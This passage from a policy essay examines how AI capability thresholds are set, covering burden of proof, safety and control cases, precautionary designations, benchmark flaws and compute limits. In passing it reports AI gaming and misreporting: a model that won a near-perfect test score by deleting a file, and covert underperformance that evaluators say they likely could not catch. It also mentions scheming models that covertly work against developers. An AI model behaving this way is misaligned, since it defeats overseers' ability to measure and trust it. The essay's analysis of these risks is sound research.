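Bova and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody knows the real value of r for any dangerous capability. They also assume that tests never give false alarms. But the last case closely resembles the real situation, since developers set thresholds just beyond what existing models can do, where there has been little to test. The delay may continue even after a test detects the capability. Bova and colleagues warn that people working to a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend their effort justifying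 the dismissal.

### Making the developer prove it

One response is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the threshold applies to a model unless its developer shows that the model is below it. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer has to apply the safeguards.

The developer would usually present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a paper on models that might covertly work against their developers, reported in 2024 that AI companies were relying mainly on "inability arguments", which claim that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to prevent it.

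*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of such an argument:

1. A red team has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause unacceptable harm.
2. It has designed stand-in tasks that a system must be able to do in order to cause harm in those ways.
3. The system fails the tasks, even after training on them.
4. That kind of training reliably brings out the abilities the tasks require.
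5. The system won't acquire these abilities while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to cause harm as the users and the system are.

This list includes all of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions. In a safety case, the developer has to state them where a reviewer can object, though stating them doesn't make them more likely to be true. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might divide the argument into a separate claim for each dangerous capability, but it doesn't claim that the result would be good enough even for near-future systems.

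A developer who can't make an inability argument can try a "control argument", which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes as the claim that a system could cause serious harm but restrictions keep it from doing so. This may justify releasing the model, but the developer is conceding that the model is above the capability threshold and defending the safeguards instead.

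The argument that lists and tests interfere with each other rests partly on the premise that a prohibition binds only if somebody can show a breach. Reversing the burden of proof removes that premise. Under the imaginary ban on models that can do a week of AI research, the developer would have to argue convincingly that no permitted combination of tools and prompts lets the model complete half of the fifty projects, instead of the regulator having to find one that does.

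The rest of the circularity remains. A developer can't show that a model is below a level that nobody has described, so somebody still has to write the list. The evidence still comes mostly from tests, and people will keep learning from those tests what the list should have included. Timing also remains a problem, because a safety case for a finished model comes too late for a rule against creating it, and one written before training has to rely on forecasts.

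The reversal mainly changes who loses out when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose c is the burden of applying safeguards, h is the harm from going without them if the model is over the threshold, and q is the probability that it is over. If the safeguards work, applying them is worthwhile whenever q × h is greater than c. When the possible harm is a thousand times as large as the burden, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but the inequality explains why a company might protect against a capability that it doubts its model has.

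### The first precautionary designations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy placed the burden of proof on the company to rule a capability out. As Anthropic explained in May 2025, the policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet shown it to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

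Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need a higher level of protection. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the higher level, so it applied that level as a precaution while it continued testing. The company also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

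The safeguards included separate AI models that check conversations and block help with such weapons, as well as more than a hundred security controls against theft. Anthropic expected them to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some requests wrongly. It could withdraw the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose results were too far below the threshold to raise the same doubt.

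Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong protections. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI then used almost the same wording for GPT-5.

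In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI's next level in cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

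On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion a day earlier, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. Until then, people inside the company had been working with a possibly Critical model under weaker controls, which is the kind of delay Bova and colleagues describe.

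The company spent the following weeks trying to settle the question. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high because the model's training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized from the same software.

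OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than the previous model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A model can't have memorised an attack on a flaw that nobody knew about, so those two successes are better evidence than the perfect score.

Experts at OpenAI also had Astra try to break into widely used, well-defended software, including a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into both. Its first success against the browser turned out to be on a version without some of the usual protections, so the experts asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded again. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the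 first model the company had placed at that level.

These successes leave little doubt that Astra can attack some well-defended software without help. But the first condition requires "many" such systems, and a couple of successes don't establish that. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time and computing power. Either way, somebody had to decide how many targets count as "many" and how strong their defences must be.

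OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra fell below the pass mark on all four of the current tests for that level, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. On one test, Astra scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.6. OpenAI acknowledges that pass marks are difficult to set for most of these tests, and it describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also found that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This doesn't show that Astra is Critical in biology, but it suggests that OpenAI reverses the burden of proof only once a model has done well enough to cause alarm. Under a full reversal, low scores on four uncertain tests wouldn't be enough to rule out the Critical level.

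### When every new model is over the line

An obvious objection to precautionary designation is that it triggers too often. As models approach a threshold, it becomes harder to show that any of them is below it, so a developer will eventually designate every leading model as above it. The designation then no longer distinguishes between those models. Someone who learns that a new model is High in biology can't tell whether it could help a novice or whether its developer just couldn't rule that out.

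In September 2026, fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, Astra, as High in biology as a precaution. Astra had exceeded the pass mark on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the pass mark of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to refuse, but it also means a model can pass by refusing more often. OpenAI says that laboratory trials with human subjects might eventually change its conclusion.

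In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the science of evaluation couldn't show whether they had passed them. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that thresholds would help create agreement about AI risks, but the uncertainty left it with only a "weak external case" for action by the whole industry. A competitor or a government can reasonably ask why it should accept expensive restrictions when the company proposing them isn't sure that the danger exists.

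Defenders of precaution can reply that a designation is meant to get safeguards in place, which doesn't require settling what the model can do. If the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, a long run of false alarms is tolerable. A precautionary designation can also be temporary, as with Astra, where OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite judgement in 25 days. A developer can still publish detailed results, so nobody has to rely on the designation alone.

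The reply works for safeguards, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, because a government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry needs more evidence than one company's worry. The doubt was also easy to resolve in cybersecurity, since a working attack on real software is hard to dispute. Nobody can test a biological weapon in the same way. Once a company has safeguards in place, it may also have little reason to pay for a long laboratory trial to find out whether they were necessary.

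A clause could record two different findings, "shown to be above" and "not shown to be below", and require the developer to say what evidence would settle whether a model with the second finding is above or below the threshold. Both findings could trigger the same safeguards. A regulator could then see whether models were treated as above the threshold because they had shown the capability in tests or because the tests could no longer rule it out.

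The balance is different when the consequence is a ban. A developer would have to stop work on any model it couldn't clear, so the cost c in the inequality would include everything the model might have been useful for. Barnett and Thiergart accept this because they want development to halt when developers can't justify their assumptions. But drafters who reversed the burden of proof for a red line would in effect draw it lower than the treaty's wording suggests. The ban would begin at the level where developers could no longer prove a model safe, and that level would rise or fall with the quality of the tests.

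## Thresholds written as test scores

If the point at which a ban applies in practice depends on how good the tests are, developers can't know in advance which models it covers. Drafters could remove this uncertainty by writing the test into the rule, so that a model is defined as having the forbidden capability only if it reaches a certain score on a named test. This would be the kind of operational definition Bridgman wanted for physics.

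### The case for a number

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) blame the instability of American policy on the lack of an agreed measurement. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and AI models. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government could do this easily because it had never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent. Without a settled view of what would count as evidence of the danger, nobody had to show that it had passed.

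One proposal is to base controls on benchmarks for specific dangerous tasks. In the cybersecurity benchmark, for instance, a model would try to write working attacks on flawed software in a sealed environment, and testers would record how often it succeeded and how long it took. If a model could find security holes in testing using a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds immediately.

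When a threshold is written as a test score, anyone who has the test can repeat it and check the verdict. No company can reinterpret "50%" the way it can reinterpret "substantially". A developer can run the test months before a release and plan accordingly. A government that wants to relax the rule has to change the test or the pass mark, which people will notice.

Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation in words rather than by a score, as the intentional use or immediate capability of an AI system to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict or materially help someone do either. They also want each benchmark's designers to state what it measures and what it doesn't. Their definition would still hold if a benchmark turned out to be bad. But the score would still decide when controls began, so most problems with scores would affect their proposal too.

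Gekker and colleagues say a usable threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat and be easy to resolve. A score can also meet all three criteria. In their example of employees who might attack the infrastructure they work on, a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. Testers could run the code against the security products certified for such sites and count the successes.

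Even this threshold needs a few more numbers. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts and count ten or more successes as crossing the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 8% would still reach ten about 28% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 12% would fall short about 23% of the time. Drafters would have to set the number of attempts and decide which of these two errors they would rather risk.

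### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model must write a fix for each problem without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the flawed ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many faults that the review missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the grading tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three separate software faults, but the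 description covered only one.

At least 82 problems (59.4% of the 138), or 16.4% of the whole set, were faulty. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, so a threshold of 85% would have been almost out of reach through programming skill alone. But models had other ways of getting points. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it knew about a required parameter from the software's release notes.

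OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but within months it had audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. Leading models had already reached 80.3%. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so these models passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too lenient to catch an incomplete fix.

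FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI warned in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

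According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The consultancy collected these scores from different places, and the figures have wide margins of error. If they are even roughly right, a ban on models scoring above 50% would not have applied to GPT-5.5 until somebody corrected the answer key.

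Stable rankings reassure a customer choosing between models, but they don't help with a threshold, which compares a model's score with a fixed number. The errors in FrontierMath also seem to have made models look weaker than they were, as did most of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. For a rule about dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it.

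### When the number changes and the model doesn't

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Suppose a law had restricted every model with a time horizon of at least ten hours. A model measured at 12 hours in February would have been restricted. If METR's fix had cut its value by the full 20%, it would have measured 9.6 hours in April and no longer been restricted, although nobody had changed the model. The same could have happened to any model measured at between 10 and 12.5 hours.

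Drafters could prevent this by freezing the calculation as it stood when they wrote the law. Courts would then have to enforce numbers that METR no longer considered correct.

Smaller revisions are common. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with, because they kept running out. In January 2026, it found errors in its grading of one Tier 4 problem and its wording of another. Two versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit for both problems, each worth about two percentage points because there were only 48 private problems.

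A score can also depend on the internet connection. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts ran into connection errors, and Epoch generally had to mark such attempts as wrong.

Epoch AI was right to fix its mistakes and publish the changes. Researchers can tolerate benchmark scores that shift by a few points, but a developer whose product becomes illegal at a score of 50% would probably contest each point in court.

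### How long a hard test lasts

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a legislature had set a threshold of 50% at the start and scores had risen steadily, a model would have crossed it in less than four months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

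FrontierMath lasted only slightly longer. Digital Applied reports that when FrontierMath launched in November 2024, each of the six models tested solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in mid-2025. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in one run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4. Some of that rise came from corrections to the answer key, so it overstates how much the models improved.

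Near the top of the scale, a single answer can decide whether a model meets a threshold. Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which means it solved 36 of the 41 private problems. One more correct answer would have put it above 90%.

A threshold can still work after models saturate the test it is based on. If models become dangerous at a score of 50% and every new model scores 90%, the rule should apply to all of them. But the same test can't be used for a higher threshold. Suppose one level of ability calls for tighter security and a second, higher level calls for a ban. Once models answer nearly every question, the test can't show how close they are to the second level. Somebody has to write a harder test, choose a new pass mark and work out how the two scales relate.

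Gekker and colleagues recommend that test designers estimate in advance how long a set of evaluations will remain useful and plan its replacement. A law could do the same by giving each pass mark an expiry date. However, drafters would then have to keep agreeing on new tests, even though using a test score was meant to avoid those arguments.

### Training towards the test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gupta and Reddie use this argument against limits on training compute but concede that developers can optimise against benchmarks as well.

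So far, most developers have wanted high scores. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who admitted that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. Developers are also thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the problems in SWE-bench, which has much the same effect as having the model memorise the answers.

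Models can also be trained on test problems by accident. SWE-bench problems come from public code, which developers use as training data. To see how much had leaked, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the fix, including line numbers.

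A legal threshold would reverse the incentive, because a developer would want its model to score below it. For example, if the threshold were writing code that gets past certified security products 10% of the time, a developer could train its model to write code that those products catch but leave it just as good at evading others. The score might fall from 12% to 9% while the danger to most networks stayed the same.

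So leaked answers would tend to put harmless models over the threshold, while deliberate training would keep dangerous ones under it. Drafters could respond by counting any model that reached the pass mark as over the threshold, but not letting a low score clear a model if other evidence showed that it had the capability described in words. This would remove most of the incentive to train a model to score low. It would also remove some of the certainty that made a score attractive, since a model with a low score could still be judged over the threshold.

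### What construct validity requires

According to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, writing in 1955 and quoted by Branford and Kraft, a test needs construct validity whenever people interpret it as a measure of some quality that is "not 'operationally defined'". Strictly speaking, then, a threshold defined as a score doesn't need construct validity. But legislators who ban a score want to prevent attacks, so somebody has to show that the score is related to attacks.

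Part of that job is checking that the tasks measure the capability. Several developers and researchers have measured cyber skills with problems from CSAW, a student hacking competition. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these problems test harmless general computer science skills, such as finding a path through a maze.

Passing the test must also require the capability it is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, a model can get the right answer by guessing or by eliminating the wrong ones. In one debugging task, a model had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced no output and received a nearly perfect score.

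The difficulty scale also needs checking. Some researchers rate hacking problems by how long the first human team took to solve them, which can make some cryptography problems look much harder than they are. If a problem involves trying every possible key, a team may see the solution in minutes and then wait hours for the computer to finish.

Finally, the score should predict what a model can do outside the test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Gupta and Reddie object that a model could answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable way of making a chemical weapon. They want regulators to test models' abilities as well as their knowledge.

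Many benchmarks come without such evidence, including almost half of those in the review by Bean and colleagues (2025), which Branford and Kraft cite. The omission is partly excusable, since most of these benchmarks weren't designed for legal use. But because of it, regulators can't simply adopt an existing benchmark as it is.

### Secret questions and numbered versions

Benchmark developers usually guard against leaked answers by keeping the questions secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the private ones. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

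This arrangement makes cheating easier to detect, because a model trained on the problems OpenAI could see should do better on those than on the rest. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If the model were equally good at both groups, we would expect three or four of the eight to be unseen problems. Eight problems are too few to prove much, but they show no sign of cheating.

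Outsiders can't check a test's questions if they are secret. A developer whose model is banned because of a score would have to trust that the hidden answers are right, and 42% of FrontierMath's problems, most of which are hidden, had errors. Publishing the questions lets people find mistakes but also lets the answers into training data. A regulator could publish old questions each year and replace them with new ones, but it would have to pay experts to write them indefinitely.

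A rule that refers to a numbered version of a test, such as "version 1.1.4", keeps the same meaning when the maintainers revise the test, but it also keeps that version's known errors. If the rule refers to the latest version instead, the maintainers change the law whenever they correct a problem.

Both measures keep a test trustworthy for longer, but people still have to choose a capability and a pass mark before testing, then learn from the results whether they chose well. If a rule follows the latest version of a test, the test's maintainers do this work instead of the rule's drafters.

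### Comparing models with people

Drafters could set the pass mark at the level of human experts instead of picking a number like 50%. People outside the field can understand what that mark means, and it doesn't depend on how well existing models do.

Setting a threshold at "human level" requires deciding which humans to test. Digital Applied describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong students and experts attempted 23 of FrontierMath's easier problems. They averaged 19% and collectively solved 35%. Either number could serve as the human level, and specialists working on problems in their own fields would presumably have scored higher. A human baseline also depends on how much time people get, whether they can look things up and what they earn for a good result. Paying a few dozen virologists or security researchers to take a long test is expensive, and it has to happen again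 whenever the test changes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers use expert performance as a threshold for ruling out danger. If a novice with a model still performs well below expert level on a key task, they take this as evidence that the model hasn't removed the obstacle the task poses. As the Forum notes, this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The threshold is too high if a mediocre chemist can already cause a disaster.

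Human baselines reduce this circularity, because drafters could use people's scores to set the level before any model comes close to it. They would still have to choose the tasks, and beating people on a test might not show whether a model is dangerous, as with the virology questions that models answer better than experts do.

### Tests as hard as the feared act

Most tests are much easier than causing the harm people fear. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit evaluation", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use within about a year. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

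In the ideal experiment for biological weapons, capable people without relevant expertise would receive some basic equipment and a model, along with instructions to make and release a weapon. A control group would attempt the same task without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky proposes having participants do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans. He mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had recent physics PhDs try to design a nuclear bomb without access to classified information.

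Limit evaluations for other dangers look quite different. For cyberattacks, experts like those a moderately resourced state employs could use the model to attack consenting organisations, then explain how they got in. For political persuasion, an expert could design a campaign around an AI chatbot, and researchers could compare the campaign's cost per changed vote with that of television advertising.

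A model that passes might still lack the capability, because real attackers don't work under controlled conditions. But developers would have no harder test to run, so Karnofsky argues that they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. In effect, the test serves as the working definition of the capability only when developers have no further way to check for it.

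A limit evaluation also helps testers design cheaper tests. If passing it requires a certain skill, testers can check for that skill alone, because a model without it would fail the evaluation. A model that has the skill needs a harder test. This works only if the skill is necessary, and testers can be wrong about that. For example, they might assume that a model has to write malicious software to pass, when it could instead talk employees out of their passwords.

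Testing a harmless task in place of the dangerous one comes closer than any other fix to removing the threshold's circular dependence on test results. Specialists can describe the dangerous act from what they know about weapons or crime, and testers can use that description to decide how hard the test should be, so neither group has to wait for earlier results. The uncertainty is then about how much the harmless task differs from the real one, which nobody can measure safely. Timing also becomes a bigger problem, because this kind of test needs a finished model and may take months.

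### Three ways to assess a model

Limit evaluations are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so developers need a way to choose which models to run them on. The Frontier Model Forum divides current practice into three types of assessment and suggests moving to a more demanding type when a cheaper one can't show that a model is safe enough.

| Assessment | What testers do | What can make a reassuring result wrong |
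|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare benchmark scores with those of an earlier model | The benchmarks miss a new kind of ability |
| Bottleneck | Test a skill that experts think attackers lack | The experts chose the wrong skill, or attackers combine several models |
| Threat simulation | Have people or the model act out much of an attack | The study is too small, or a slightly different scenario would succeed |

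A relative assessment can clear a new model if it is weaker than one that people already consider safe without safeguards. It can also clear a model of similar ability to one that is safe because of its safeguards, provided the new model gets the same protection. The method is quick and usually enough for a model far from any threshold. But someone must have judged the earlier model by other means, so the method moves the problem of circularity to that judgement. It also inherits every fault in the benchmarks. The Forum names SWE-bench as a common choice for measuring how well models work on their own.

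In a bottleneck assessment, the circularity lies in the judgment of the specialists who decide what holds attackers back. The Forum warns that a model might fail with today's tools and pass with better ones in a few months, so it suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time.

Threat simulations can work even if nobody has identified the right bottleneck. If novices succeed with a model's help for a reason no expert had thought of, researchers will still see that they succeeded and can revise the list of dangerous abilities. Somebody has to choose the scenario, so simulations still depend partly on earlier judgments about what is dangerous, but they give people their best chance of discovering that the list was wrong.

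Such a result is hard to turn into a pass mark. In a bioweapons study, the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. Success in the study therefore doesn't translate directly into success outside it, and the Forum reports no consensus on how to convert one into the other. Because these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them from time to time to assess the general level of risk, rather than for every release. Developers would then have to judge models released between studies by comparing them with the last ones studied.

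## Limits on training compute in place of capabilities

A limit on training compute can be applied before a model is trained, because developers can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will take. Benchmarks, bottleneck tests and threat simulations all need a finished model. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement that would use such a limit to ban large training runs, regardless of what the resulting models could do.

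### Why MIRI settles for compute

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it may be too late to contain a model by the time anyone has measured its capabilities, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why it may be too late to control a dangerous model once it has been trained. A leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. The rival would have to worry about every small cluster that could run the model, instead of the few large ones that could train it.

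A limit on training compute can be applied before a model is trained because it doesn't depend on evaluation results. It is also hard to exceed by accident, and outsiders can check compliance by monitoring the chips. MIRI compares such a limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

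Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the following limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

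A developer planning a training run in the monitored range must open its code and training data to inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. An international technical body can pause the run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The body can also make exceptions to the limits, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

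The draft defines superintelligence, the danger it is meant to prevent, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to show that the training run was too large.

Many models that existed in 2025 were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

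To enforce the limits, governments would have to move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI assumes that an owner of 16 chips would use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's usual speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and would get half of the maximum speed in practice. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so the chips would perform

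16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate they would need about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks a run of that length would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it. The same chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

The calculation is less reassuring for a larger hidden cluster. If the chips worked together just as efficiently, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 10,000 would take 28 hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from one open-source analysis that satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors would also have sales records, whistleblowers and spies, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. MIRI nevertheless admits that clusters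 of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

### Controls on research

A compute limit doesn't hold capabilities steady if researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop their citizens from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, publish or teach it. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list.

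American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because the clusters that governments have to find would otherwise keep getting smaller, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

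These controls bring judgements about capability back into the agreement. One of the restricted categories is research that would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence. Officials may not be able to tell whether a new technique would do this until someone has trained a model with it and tested the result.

### The same limit two years later

The speed of algorithmic progress determines how long a compute limit stays meaningful without research controls. MIRI's draft relies on a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If it falls by a factor g each year, then a run of C operations t years from now can do what

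C × g^t

operations can do today. With g = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years will match one of 9 × 10^24 today. That is about twice what DeepSeek-R1 took, and just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly reduction at several times, "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction, including gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training.

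The table applies these rates to the 10^24 limit. The third column shows how low the limit would have to be in two years to allow no more capability than it does now, and the last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach that lower limit.

| Yearly gain | What a 10^24 run in two years would match today | Limit needed in two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
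| 10 times | 10^26 | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |

If progress is tenfold a year, then after two years the prohibition would have to start at the level where the draft now only begins monitoring. At the two higher rates, it would have to start lower still, among training runs that now need no approval. Research controls can't prevent progress that happens before countries adopt them. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and one year has already passed.

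Nobody knows which row is right, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, research controls that banned only new algorithms would do little, because developers could keep improving their data. The draft's definition of training methods does include selecting and generating data, so inspectors would have to judge data sets as well as code.

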